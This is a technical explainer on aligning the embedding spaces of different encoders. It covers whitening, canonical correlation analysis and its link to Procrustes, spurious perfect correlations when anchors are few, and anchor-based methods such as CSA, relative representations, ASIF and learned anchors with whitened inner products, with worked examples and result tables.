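This is hard to maximize directly because the score variances in the denominator depend on the directions chosen. Whitening removes this dependence by rescaling a space so that every direction has unit variance and its coordinates are uncorrelated. Multiplying each centred vector by Cx^(−1/2) whitens the first space. This matrix rotates the vectors to the principal axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates them back.

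Now write α for Cx^(1/2)a and β for Cy^(1/2)b. The correlation becomes

βᵀTα / (|α||β|), with T = Cy^(−1/2) M Cx^(−1/2).

T is the cross-covariance of the whitened anchors. For unit vectors α and β, the maximum of βᵀTα is the largest singular value of T, and the corresponding singular vectors reach it. Whitening turns directions with uncorrelated scores into perpendicular directions, so the remaining singular vectors give the remaining canonical directions in order.

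1. Subtract each space's mean.
2. Whiten each space.
3. Compute T, the cross-covariance of the whitened anchors.
4. Take its singular value decomposition, T = UΣVᵀ. The singular values are the canonical correlations, from largest to smallest.
5. Keep the first k columns of U and V. Centre and whiten any new item with the means and matrices from the anchors, then multiply it by Vᵀ if it comes from the first space and by Uᵀ if it comes from the second.

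CCA gives every item k coordinates, whichever space it came from, and a search can rank items by cosine similarity. The two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, so CCA doesn't need the padding that Procrustes does.

### Procrustes on whitened data

Steps 3 and 4 are the first two steps of the Procrustes solution, applied to whitened anchors. Procrustes then forms Q = UVᵀ and compares Qx with y, whereas CCA compares Vᵀx with Uᵀy. If the spaces have equal dimensions and CCA keeps every direction, the two comparisons are equivalent, because multiplying both vectors by U changes no distance or angle. Roschmann and colleagues prove the equivalence with the same change of variables as above. CCA also ranks the directions, so the weakest can be dropped.

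Whitening also makes the result invariant to invertible linear changes in either space. Replacing every x with Gx, where G is any invertible matrix, changes the covariance to GCxGᵀ, and the new whitened vectors are a rotated or reflected copy of the old ones. The matrix that connects them is (GCxGᵀ)^(−1/2) G Cx^(1/2), and multiplying it by its own transpose gives the identity. The singular value decomposition absorbs this rotation or reflection, so the canonical correlations and the final coordinates stay the same.

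In the earlier example, the best rotation from A to C put the test item at (−1, 2) instead of (−3, 2), because C contains a threefold stretch. CCA avoids this error by whitening both spaces first. Along the two axes, the anchors have variances of 2 and 0.5 in A, and 4.5 and 2 in C. Dividing the cross-covariance by the matching standard deviations gives a matrix T with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Both singular values of T are 1, so A and C have two canonical correlations of exactly 1. The test item is at (1.41, 1.41) in whitened A. Rotating it by 90 degrees gives (−1.41, 1.41), which is exactly its partner's position in whitened C.

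Standardizing each coordinate also worked in this case, but only because the stretch ran along the axes. The shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) leaves the two coordinates of the anchors with a correlation of 0.45, which rescaling each coordinate separately cannot remove. Whitening removes it, and the correlations with A are again both 1.

### What whitening costs

Whitening distorts the distances within each space. The test item is nearer to anchor 1 in A and to anchor 2 in C, but after whitening it is at distance 1.41 from both anchors in both spaces. The two spaces now agree, but each has lost the original difference between the item's distances to the two anchors.

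In real embeddings the bigger problem is noise, because CCA gives a direction the same weight as one with a hundred times its standard deviation, and directions with so little variance may hold mostly noise. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* gives evidence that the high-variance directions are the ones that matter. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and found that the subspace two networks shared lay mainly along the directions of greatest variance. In the 64-unit layer before the classifier, this subspace had only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Averaging all 64 canonical correlations therefore gives most of the weight to directions in which the networks have little in common.

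Kornblith et al. (2019) trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts and matched each layer of one copy with the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer in the same position. The mean canonical correlation picked the right layer 1.4% of the time, and the mean squared canonical correlation 10.6%. Centred kernel alignment, which compares the dot products between items and so gives more weight to high-variance directions, picked it 99.3% of the time. CCA did much better on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

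Both results suggest that the raw list of correlations needs pruning before anyone relies on it. Neither settles how well CCA works for alignment, since it can find useful directions even when its score is a poor way to compare networks.

### Perfect correlations from unrelated data

With too few anchors, CCA gives perfect correlations between unrelated spaces. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023) explain this geometrically in *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis*. The values of one coordinate over all n anchors form a vector in an n-dimensional space. The p coordinates of the first embedding space give p such vectors, which span a subspace of up to p dimensions. The second embedding space likewise gives a subspace of up to q dimensions. Every set of scores aᵀx is a vector in the first subspace, every set of scores bᵀy is a vector in the second, and their correlation is the cosine of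 the angle between them.

Centring makes each list sum to zero, which confines both subspaces to n − 1 dimensions. (*Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional normal vectors* (2014) likewise counts n − 1 effective samples after centring.) If p + q is greater than n − 1, the subspaces must overlap, just as two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share a line. Any vector in the overlap is a set of scores from both spaces at once, so its correlation is exactly 1. The number of such correlations is at least

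p + q − (n − 1),

whatever the data. For two encoders with 384 dimensions each and 500 anchors, that is 768 − 499 = 269 of the 384 correlations. They would all equal 1 even if one of the encoders produced random numbers. It takes 769 anchors to bring the guaranteed number down to zero. At the other extreme, if either space alone has n − 1 or more dimensions, every correlation is 1.

In the small example, with four anchors in two dimensions, the formula guarantees 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 perfect correlation, so only the second correlation of 1 between A and C was evidence of a relationship. Swapping the partners of anchors 1 and 2 in C makes half the pairs wrong and changes the canonical correlations to 1 and 0.

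Kornblith and colleagues object to similarity measures that are unaffected by invertible linear transformations, such as CCA, when a space has at least as many dimensions as there are items. The formula shows that the problem begins earlier, once the dimensions of the two spaces together exceed n − 1. This hurts alignment on new items. The anchors fit perfectly along 269 directions, and ranking by correlation cannot separate the real directions from the accidental ones because all of them have a correlation of 1. Correlations measured on held-out pairs are a much better guide.

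With more than p + q anchors, perfect correlations are no longer guaranteed, but the estimates are still too high. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, simulated two 20-dimensional data sets with three real correlations, of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Even with 200 samples, ten times the dimension, the other 17 estimated correlations were so far above their true value of zero that it was impossible to tell by eye how many were real.

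CCA misestimates the directions as well as the correlations. In one simulation, Bykhovskaya and Gorin used spaces of 1,000 and 1,500 dimensions, 8,000 samples and a single true correlation of 0.7. Their formula predicts a sample correlation of about 0.81. The estimated scores were about 25 degrees from the true ones in the first space and 30 degrees in the second. Bykhovskaya and Gorin proved that this error does not shrink if the dimensions grow in proportion to the sample size, and a weak enough correlation does not stand out from the noise.

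### Reducing, shrinking and weighting

The most common remedy is to run PCA on each space first and apply CCA to the leading components. Song and colleagues note that the total number of components kept from the two spaces must not exceed the number of samples (or one fewer, after centring). This limit only prevents guaranteed perfect correlations, and the best number of components is usually much lower. They proved that each additional component raises every estimated correlation, so keeping too many inflates them all. Keeping too few may discard the shared signal.

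In their simulation, each data set had 20 dimensions and 30 samples, with three shared signals and two stronger signals that were unrelated between the sets. Keeping five principal components from each set gave about the right correlations, while keeping more overestimated them and keeping fewer underestimated them. PCA ranks directions by variance, so reaching the shared signals meant also keeping the two stronger, unrelated ones. An image encoder may well have similar high-variance directions, for lighting or camera angle, that no caption mentions.

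Applying PCA before CCA also loses some of CCA's tolerance of linear changes, because stretching a space can change which directions have the most variance, and therefore which ones PCA keeps. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe the combination as unaffected by linear changes, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that this is true only if PCA keeps the same subspace.

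Researchers who compare networks call the combination SVCCA, for singular vector CCA. Gorbett and Jana applied it to pairs of text-embedding models, keeping the top 64 or 128 components, and found consistently high correlations across several data sets. Yoon, Yue and Kim (*Escaping Plato's Cave*, 2025) used it on image and text models, reducing both to 10 dimensions. The score was clearly higher for photographs with their own captions than with unrelated ones, but it barely differed between the true captions and versions with one detail changed, such as a swapped relation or a replaced object. So a high SVCCA score can show that two spaces share their broad structure, but it is weak evidence that a search across them would find the right item.

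Ridge regularization is gentler than PCA because it adds a penalty λ to each covariance matrix before the inversion instead of dropping low-variance directions. The first space is whitened by (XXᵀ + λI)^(−1/2), and the second by the same formula with Y. Directions with much more variance than λ are whitened almost fully, while those with much less stay small. If λ is zero, the method is ordinary CCA. If λ is very large, both whitening matrices are nearly multiples of the identity, and the directions become those that Procrustes gets from the plain cross-covariance. Intermediate values interpolate between CCA and Procrustes, and held-out anchors can help choose λ.

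With λ = 2, the correlations between A and C fall from 1 and 1 to 0.80 and 0.67. The correlations for the swapped pairs fall from 1 and 0 to 0.74 and 0. Perfect correlations are no longer automatic, but the leading correlation alone is still not enough to detect the swapped pairs.

The other remedy uses the correlations themselves, either by dropping the directions with the smallest ones or by giving those directions less weight. The free linear map of the previous section already does the second. Substituting the decomposition of T into the least-squares solution W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ gives

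W = Cy^(1/2) UΣVᵀ Cx^(−1/2).

From right to left, the factors of this map whiten the first space, rotate it onto the canonical directions, multiply each direction by its correlation and undo the whitening of the second space. For a direction with a correlation of 0.3, the prediction moves only 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the input, which is the best guess when the rest of the variation is unpredictable.

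### CSA: connecting image and text encoders

Li, Chinchali and Topcu (2024), in *CSA*, built a complete image–text system out of these parts. CSA stands for canonical similarity analysis. It takes a frozen image encoder and a frozen text encoder, fits CCA on matching pairs, and scores an image x against a text y by

S(x, y) = Σ ρᵢ uᵢ vᵢ / (|u||v|).

Here u and v are the canonical coordinates of the image and the text, ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation, and the sum and the vector lengths cover only the first s directions. The score is the cosine similarity with each term weighted by ρᵢ, so directions on which images and texts are weakly correlated add little to it.

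CSA requires no neural network training, and with 35,000 pairs the calculation took less than ten minutes on a 64-core processor. Li and colleagues used DINOv2 (1,536 dimensions) for images and GTR (768 dimensions) for text. They compared CSA with a CLIP model trained on two billion image–text pairs and with ASIF, an earlier method that scores an image against a text using their similarities to a set of anchors.

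The weighting matters because most of the correlations are low. On 41,000 news photographs with captions, they were concentrated between 0.2 and 0.4. Many of these correlations could be noise, since the formula that Bykhovskaya and Gorin use gives correlations of up to about 0.33 for two unrelated data sets of this size.

CSA matched CLIP at classifying the photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, after fitting on only 35,000 pairs. Li and colleagues describe this as 50,000 times fewer pairs than CLIP needed. However, the comparison favours CSA because its pairs were ImageNet photographs with captions of the form "This is an image of" followed by the class, and the test used the same captions. CSA had therefore seen about 35 labelled examples of each class, whereas CLIP had no training on the task. If the text space had one coordinate per class, CCA would be the same as linear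 discriminant analysis, a classical method for supervised classification. In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings with the same number of labelled photographs. It was ten percentage points more accurate than CLIP without this training, and five points more accurate than a similar classifier on CSA's embeddings.

CSA was robust to wrong labels, and still classified about 70% of the photographs correctly when half of the training labels were shuffled at random. Shuffling does not change either covariance matrix, because neither depends on the pairing. Random wrong pairs cancel out in the cross-covariance, so on average it shrinks by half but keeps its directions. All the correlations therefore fall together, and the ranking of captions hardly changes.

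Retrieval is a harder test because the captions are all different and the system must pick one from thousands. Li and colleagues used Flickr30k, a set of photographs with five captions each. They give two sizes for the training set, the smaller being 5,000 images with 25,000 captions. The table shows Recall@1 in both directions for different values of s. The last column shows how well the score detected mislabelled ImageNet photographs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

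| Directions kept | Image to text | Text to image | Mislabelled images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18.1% | 15.2% | 0.54 |
| 50 | 53.9% | 41.2% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 58.3% | 43.8% | 0.65 |
| 200 | 59.3% | 44.7% | not tested |
| 500 | 56.3% | 41.7% | 0.72 |
| 750 (700 for mislabelled images) | 50.2% | 40.1% | 0.73 |
| CLIP | 92.9% | 79.5% | 0.66 |
| ASIF | 25.6% | 0.1% | 0.50 |

CSA found the right caption for 59% of images, far better than ASIF but well below CLIP's 93%. Its retrieval performance peaked at about 200 directions and then declined, as expected if the later directions held mostly noise, but adding directions kept improving its detection of mislabelled photographs. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of candidates, since retrieval compares each query with thousands of items and detection compares an image with one label. The labels may matter too, because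 with 1,000 fixed captions and many photographs of each, even the weaker directions can help separate the classes.

Results for other kinds of data depended heavily on the encoders, because a linear method can only connect information that the encoders have already made easy to extract. After fitting on 3,777 pairs, CSA matched a jointly trained audio–text model, CLAP, at checking the genre tags of music clips, but it used CLAP's own audio encoder, which had already learned from text. With 5,000 examples, CSA could also search laser scans of a city for the place that matched a written description. It did this about as well as a specialized system that searched with another scan, but its scan encoder came from that system. When Li and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with simple statistics of pen movements and tried to match these to handwritten letters, CSA scored 0.58 with images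 and 0.54 with text, where 0.5 is chance.

All of these fits used hundreds or thousands of pairs. In tests by Roschmann and colleagues, CSA fell to about chance with 100 to 500 image-text pairs, as the counting formula would suggest. With fewer pairs than dimensions, every sample correlation is 1, so the weights that CSA relies on are uninformative.

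## Relative representations

Procrustes and CCA both estimate a transformation from the anchors and then apply it to every other item. Moschella and colleagues compared items across models without estimating a transformation. They described each item by a list of its similarities to the anchors, measured inside the item's own space, and compared these lists. They called each list a relative representation.

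1. Choose n anchors and put them in a fixed order.
2. Embed the anchors with each encoder.
3. For any other item, compute the cosine similarity between its vector and each anchor's vector from the same encoder. The n results, in order, are the item's relative representation.
4. Compare these lists directly, or train a classifier or decoder on the lists from one encoder and then give it lists from another.

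The seventh number in each list is the similarity to anchor 7, whichever encoder produced it, so the lists are comparable even though the original vectors are not. The lists also have the same length, even when one encoder uses 384 dimensions and the other 768. You can add a new encoder at any time by embedding the anchors with it, without fitting a map to the encoders already in use.

### What cosine similarity ignores

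Cosine similarity divides a dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and a rotation or reflection changes neither. Scaling a whole space by a factor s multiplies both by s², so their ratio stays the same.

With only anchors 1 and 2 from the running example, the test item (2, 1) in space A has a dot product of 4 with anchor 1. The two vectors have lengths √5 and 2, so their cosine similarity is 0.894. The item's similarity to anchor 2 is 0.447. Its list in B is also (0.894, 0.447), but in C it is (0.555, 0.832), because the threefold stretch turns the item's vector toward anchor 2. Retrieval from A to C then fails, because the item's list from A has a cosine similarity of 0.868 with its true partner's list in C but 0.894 with anchor 1's list, (1, 0).

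A shift also changes the list. For example, adding (1, 1) to every vector in A turns (0.894, 0.447) into (0.965, 0.868). Subtracting each space's mean solves this problem. Moschella and colleagues relied on the normalization layers in most networks to keep the embeddings roughly centred, but this can fail badly for language models.

So the method needs the angles between items to be about the same in both spaces. For vectors of length one, this is the condition under which Maystre and colleagues proved that a rotation brings the two spaces close together. Relative representations with cosine similarity therefore don't work for any pair of encoders that Procrustes could not align. Their main advantage is convenience, especially with many models or unequal dimensions.

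### The first experiments

In Moschella and colleagues' first test, on the FastText and Word2Vec vectors, using 300 random words as anchors raised the average cosine similarity between a word's two descriptions from 0.01 to 0.86. The mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the rank of the true match, so it equals 1 if the true match always comes first. It was 0.94 from FastText to Word2Vec and 0.98 in the other direction.

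The same test on two image encoders, with 500 anchors and CIFAR-10 photographs, gave a higher average cosine similarity of 0.97 but a mean reciprocal rank of only about 0.3. If all the lists resemble each other, both matching and non-matching lists will be similar. The average similarity is therefore a poor measure of whether the method can find individual items.

The stitching experiment joined encoders and decoders from different training runs. It used autoencoders whose decoders received relative representations from the start, with 500 anchors, four image data sets and five random seeds. Swapping decoders between runs raised the average reconstruction error from 1.6 to 101 for ordinary autoencoders and from 2.8 to 8.2 for relative ones. The swap worked for the relative autoencoders, but they reconstructed images less well than ordinary ones even before it. Classifiers lost less from training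 on relative representations. Their scores stayed within about a point of those of ordinary classifiers on six of seven data sets and dropped by two points on the seventh.

In their most practical experiment, Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to separate good from bad product reviews using an English text encoder, then tested it on reviews in other languages, each embedded by an encoder for that language alone. The anchors were either reviews machine-translated from English or 768 Wikipedia sentences available in all four languages. The table gives F1 scores in percent, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses.

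| Language of the reviews | Original vectors | Anchors from translated reviews | Anchors from Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

Anchors from Wikipedia worked nearly as well as anchors from translated reviews, except in French, even though encyclopedia sentences have little in common with product reviews. However, the task had only two classes. In a separate test between English encoders of different designs, a classifier that predicted finer star ratings scored 48.9 with its own encoder and 33.2 with a different one.

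The results for image classifiers were more mixed. Moschella and colleagues used three vision transformers and RexNet, a convolutional network, as encoders and tested every classifier on every encoder.

| Encoder the classifier was trained on | CIFAR-100 in 20 groups: own encoder | Other encoders | ImageNet: own encoder | Other encoders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RexNet | 80.2 | 53–60 | 72.6 | 37–44 |
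| ViT-base | 91.9 | 77–84 | 78.9 | 31–48 |
| ViT-base with a ResNet front end | 90.8 | 80–85 | 81.9 | 53–62 |
| ViT-small | 88.9 | 75–81 | 76.4 | 38–50 |

The classifiers trained on RexNet lost more than 20 points on CIFAR-100, and every classifier lost at least 19 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Moschella and colleagues noted that RexNet was the only encoder with more dimensions than there were anchors, and suggested that the number of anchors caused the problem. That seems doubtful, because lists too short to hold RexNet's information should also have hurt RexNet's own classifier, which lost only two points compared with its score on the original vectors. A difference in shape between RexNet's space and the others is a more likely cause, and later work supports this.

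### One matrix behind three methods

Relative representations, Procrustes and CCA all depend on the anchors' cross-covariance. Suppose that the similarity is a plain dot product and that both spaces are centred. With the anchors as the columns of X and Y, the lists for two items x and y are Xᵀx and Yᵀy, and the dot product of the lists is

(Yᵀy)·(Xᵀx) = yᵀYXᵀx = n yᵀMx,

where M = YXᵀ/n is the cross-covariance. Comparing two lists therefore amounts to multiplying x by M and comparing the result with y. However long the lists are, the anchors affect this score only through M.

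Now write M as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, with singular values σᵢ. The score becomes

yᵀMx = Σ σᵢ (uᵢ·y)(vᵢ·x),

a sum over pairs of directions, each weighted by how strongly the anchors vary together along it. Procrustes uses the same directions but replaces every σᵢ with 1. CCA does the same with the whitened cross-covariance T, while CSA keeps T's singular values, the canonical correlations ρᵢ, as weights.

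| Method | Vectors it compares | Weight on the i-th pair of directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative representations with dot products | Centred | σᵢ |
| Procrustes | Centred | 1 |
| CCA | Centred and whitened | 1 |
| CSA | Centred and whitened | ρᵢ |

The weights also determine the total score of the matching anchor pairs under each method. This total is the sum of the squared singular values of YXᵀ for relative representations and the sum of the singular values for Procrustes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* relates these two sums to each other as measures of how similar two networks are.

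With cosine similarity, the algebra is the same once every vector is scaled to length one. Comparing the lists by cosine similarity instead of a dot product divides each score by the norms of the two lists, which can change the ranking.

The weight σᵢ also distorts the similarities between items. Using all four anchors and dot products, the test item's list in A is (4, 1, −4, −1) and anchor 1's is (4, 0, −4, 0). The cosine similarity of these lists is 0.970, compared with 0.894 for the original vectors. The two items become more similar because the anchors have four times as much variance along the first axis as along the second. Kordes and Dorent (2026) explain in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* that random anchors concentrate along the directions in which the data vary most, so a list of similarities gives those directions too much weight.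 With many anchors, this squares the spectrum of the covariance, so a direction with ten times the variance of another ends up with a hundred times as much.

Their correction multiplies each vector by a power of the inverse of the anchors' second-moment matrix before taking similarities. An exponent γ sets the strength. At γ = 0 nothing changes, and at γ = 1 the lists preserve the original dot products within each space up to a constant factor. At γ = 2 the comparison is equivalent to CCA without regularization. Larger values give more weight to directions that a few anchors cannot determine well, so the best setting depends on the data.

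A linear classifier trained on the lists is equivalent to a linear classifier on the original vectors whose direction is a weighted sum of anchors. If the weights on the lists are w, the score for x is w·(Xᵀx) = (Xw)·x. Stitching the classifier to the second encoder gives the score (Yw)·y, which uses the same weights but replaces each anchor with its partner.

### ASIF: from images to text through stored pairs

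Norelli, Fumero and colleagues (2022), in *ASIF*, used captioned images as anchors to connect an image encoder with a text encoder. They reasoned that similar images tend to have similar captions, so an image and its caption should resemble the same entries in a large collection. To classify an image, they computed its similarity to every image in the collection and treated the list of similarities as if it were the relative representation of the image's ideal caption. They then chose the candidate caption whose similarities to the collection's captions were closest to that list.

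Plain lists gave only modest results, but two changes improved them greatly. The first sets all but the 800 largest similarities in each list to zero, because the many small similarities to unrelated entries would otherwise add up and outweigh the few useful ones. The second raises the remaining values to the eighth power, which shrinks a similarity of 0.5 to 0.004 but a similarity of 0.9 only to 0.43.

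These changes make the method nonlinear, so the cross-covariance formula no longer applies. The score now depends on which entries in the collection lie near both the image and the caption. This suits images and text, since Gröger and colleagues found that their embeddings match mainly in which items are neighbours. But the collection must have entries close to almost any query. Norelli and colleagues used 1.6 million captioned images from the web. The table compares their method's accuracy with that of CLIP and of LiT, which trains a text encoder to match a frozen image encoder.

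| Model | Image–text pairs | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Pet breeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 400 million | 68.6% | 68.7% | 88.9% |
| CLIP | 15 million | 31.3% | – | – |
| LiT | 10 million | 66.9% | – | – |
| ASIF, image encoder trained with labels | 1.6 million | 60.9% | 50.2% | 81.5% |
| ASIF, image encoder trained without labels | 1.6 million | 53.0% | 46.5% | 74.7% |

The 60.9% on ImageNet overstates the method's performance because the image encoder was trained on ImageNet's labels. The 53.0% result is fairer, and it is still well above what CLIP achieved with 15 million pairs. With only 10,000 pairs, ASIF reached 18%.

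Because ASIF stores its pairs and trains nothing, users can change it by adding or deleting entries. It classified satellite photographs into ten classes with 29% accuracy, compared with CLIP's 54%. After Norelli and colleagues added 100 satellite images with captions, its accuracy rose to 82%. They could also trace any prediction to at most 800 stored pairs. For example, the prediction for a photograph of a triumphal arch used captions about the arches of Titus and Constantine. If those captions had been camera file names, no encoder could have compensated for them. ASIF must keep the whole collection in memory and search it for every query, but it still ran at more than half of CLIP's speed.

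Later work has moved from storing pairs to training on them. *ReLATE* (Kim, Hong and Park, 2026) replaced the stored anchors with 512 vectors in each space, trained so that matching images and captions would get similar lists. It kept both encoders frozen and used about 83,000 captioned photographs. It also computed similarities for each image patch and each word separately, then gave more weight to the patches or words closest to each anchor, a step called pooling. The table gives average accuracy on five classification tasks and average Recall@1 on two collections of photographs.

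| Anchors | Classification | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 stored pairs, ASIF style | 29.0% | 3.9% |
| All 83,000 stored pairs, ASIF style | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| 512 learned anchors, all patches and words weighted equally | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| 512 learned anchors, weighted by similarity | 51.2% | 59.2% |

CSA, fitted on the same pairs, averaged 33.4% and 30.1%. Stored anchors did better than CSA at classification, where an item only has to land in the right region, but worse at finding individual items. Learned anchors did much better than both. However, a list of dot products with freely chosen vectors is the output of a linear layer, so learned anchors are close to a trained linear projection for each encoder. The result is therefore better evidence for training on the pairs than for describing items by their similarity to known examples.

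On Flickr30k, ReLATE found the right caption for a photograph 77% of the time and the right photograph for a caption 62% of the time. Kim and colleagues also trained it on about 220,000 captioned pathology images, using encoders for that field. It then classified tissue types with 85.6% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes), compared with 79.9% for the best pathology-specific model.

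Norelli and colleagues warned that such long lists would be hard to use for generating images from text. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports a way to generate them with at most 100 known pairs. It maps caption embeddings into the image encoder's space, where a diffusion model trained without text turns them into pictures. The method needs so few pairs because it also uses the shapes of the two spaces. Its pictures matched their captions better than those made with a linear map, on all four measures and for every number of pairs tested.

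### Choosing anchors

Each anchor contributes one number to the list, so a poor choice of anchors discards information permanently. Moschella and colleagues compared four ways of choosing 300 anchors for the word vectors: drawing words at random, picking words as far from each other as possible, taking the words nearest to cluster centres, and taking frequent words after skipping the 400 most common. The first three gave almost the same mean reciprocal rank, between 0.94 and 0.98. Restricting the choice to the 1,000 most frequent words lowered it from 0.94 to 0.84 in one direction. Random choice is therefore a reasonable default if the draw covers the whole range of items. For classification, Moschella and colleagues advise including anchors from every class. ASIF improved sharply on satellite images after only 100 additions, which shows how much coverage can matter.

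Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, describe three ways in which random anchors fail.

Redundant anchors add numbers to the list without adding information. In space A, anchors 1 and 3 lie on one line through the origin. With only these two anchors, the items (2, 1) and (2, −1) get the same list, (0.894, −0.894). An anchor set that repeats the same few directions loses such differences between items in many dimensions at once.

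When the anchors cover the space poorly, some regions have no anchor nearby. Items in those regions have low similarity to every anchor, and the small differences between these similarities do little to tell the items apart.

Anchors near the origin have unstable directions. Suppose the second model places an anchor 0.1 away from where a perfect rotation would put it, at right angles to its direction. This turns an anchor vector of length 2 by about 3 degrees, but one of length 0.1 by 45 degrees, which makes every item's similarity to that anchor unreliable. After the vectors are centred, items close to the average of the data have this problem.

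### Learned anchors and whitened inner products

Svendsen and colleagues changed both the anchors and the similarity function. They take a support set of K items that all encoders can process and learn a matrix P whose rows are non-negative weights adding up to 1. Each row defines one anchor as a weighted average of the support items. The same weights apply in every space, so the anchors still correspond to each other, and adding a new encoder only requires embedding the support set. If the differences between models are independent across items, averaging K items equally also reduces an anchor's error by a factor of √K.

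Training adjusts only P. The first loss term pulls the anchors toward cluster centres, which improves coverage. The second penalizes anchors that point in similar directions, and the third keeps their lengths near 1 after whitening, away from the origin. An optional fourth term uses several encoders. It pulls together the lists that different models produce for the same item and pushes away the lists of other items. These terms address the three failures above fairly directly.

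The second change replaces cosine similarity with the whitened inner product. For an item x and an anchor a from a space with mean μ and covariance matrix S, it is

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ).

As with CCA, applying an invertible linear map G to the embeddings does not change the result, because the covariance S becomes GSGᵀ and Gᵀ(GSGᵀ)⁻¹G = S⁻¹. Subtracting the mean also cancels any shift.

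Space A has variances of 2 and 0.5 along its two axes. The test item's whitened inner product is 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 with anchor 1 and 1 × 1 / 0.5 = 2 with anchor 2. In space C the variances are 4.5 and 2, and the whitened inner products are 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 with anchor 1 and (−3) × (−3) / 4.5 = 2 with anchor 2. The list of products is (2, 2) in both spaces, whereas cosine similarity gave two different lists.

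In practice, Svendsen and colleagues blend the covariance with 15% of a matrix that has equal variance in every direction. This stabilizes the inverse, as the ridge penalty does in regularized CCA, but the invariance is no longer exact. With their setting, the lists in A and C become (2.12, 1.63) and (1.83, 2.09). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, much better than the 0.87 of the original method.

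The whitened inner product connects relative representations to CCA. With ordinary anchors and no blending, the dot product of two relative representations is n times s = yᵀCy⁻¹MCx⁻¹x, where x and y are centred. Here s is the whitened cross-covariance applied to the whitened vectors, so it equals CSA's weighted score with every direction kept, before division by the vectors' lengths.

Svendsen and colleagues tested the combination by stitching, with 300 anchors. They held out the test encoder while learning P and trained each classifier on another encoder's lists. The baseline used 300 random anchors and cosine similarity. The table gives F1 scores in percent, with ranges over the classifiers trained on the other encoders. The first four rows are for CIFAR-100 with its classes in 20 groups, and the last three are for product reviews.

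| Test encoder | Its own classifier, original vectors | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-small | 90.3 | 71–75 | 88 |
| RexNet | 81.6 | 53–57 | 78–79 |
| ViT-base | 93.2 | 78–82 | 92 |
| ViT-base with a ResNet front end | 91.5 | 77–82 | 89–90 |
| English | 90.3 | 72–76 | 88 |
| French | 93.8 | 67–69 | 92 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 79–81 | 86–87 |

Stitching now lost between one and four points, including in the pairings with RexNet. Svendsen and colleagues used fewer anchors than Moschella and colleagues had, so a shortage of anchors can't explain the earlier losses. The baseline here does worst when classifiers receive RexNet's vectors, while in the 2022 table the classifiers trained on RexNet did worst. The figures nearly match when the two roles are swapped, so one of the tables may have them reversed.

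Each of the 300 learned anchors is an average over the support set, so the method uses more than 300 known matches. Performance levelled off only when the support set had 5,000 to 10,000 matched items, while the baseline used only 300 matches. Procrustes or a ridge map fitted on the same thousands of pairs would have been a fairer comparison.

Both changes were necessary. When Svendsen and colleagues varied them separately, learned anchors did about as well as random ones with cosine similarity. Random anchors with the whitened product often did worse than the original method. The researchers suggest that some random anchors fall close to the origin and, because the whitened product keeps information about length, produce coordinates with very little signal.

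The new method still matches classes much better than individual items. Between ViT-base and ViT-small, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.02 with random anchors to 0.28 with anchors learned in one space at a time, and to 0.40 with the term that compares several encoders. At 0.40, the true match is often not near the top of the list, although the classifiers lose almost no performance.

Retrieval worked better between small language models. Svendsen and colleagues compared GPT-2 in two sizes, TinyLlama and Gemma 3 on sentences generated from templates. Random anchors with cosine similarity gave a Recall@1 between 0.3% and 10%, while the new method gave between 82% and 96%. The hidden states of language models tend to share a large common component, which makes all cosine similarities alike and random anchors nearly useless. Subtracting the mean might have fixed much of this by itself, but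 the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the rest of the whitening.

### Translating back, and other similarity functions

Relative representations can also be used to map items from one space to the other, a method Maiorca calls inverse relative projection. It computes an item's similarities to the anchors in the first space, then finds the vector in the second space that has the same similarities to the corresponding anchors. A decoder trained on the second model's ordinary embeddings can then use this vector without retraining.

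With dot products, the second step means solving Yᵀy = Xᵀx for y. The least-squares solution is y = (YYᵀ)⁻¹YXᵀx, a linear map that again contains the cross-covariance. This map gives the 90-degree turn from A to B, but from A to C it sends the test item to (−0.33, 2) instead of (−3, 2). It divides by the stretch factor instead of multiplying by it, because the equation holds only when dot products are the same in both spaces. Solving the same equation with whitened inner products gives exactly (−3, 2).

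Users rarely know which change separates two encoders, so *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) describes computing several lists with different similarity functions and combining them into one representation. This helps only if at least one of the functions is unaffected by the actual change. The stretch in C affects both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, so combining the two would not align C with A.

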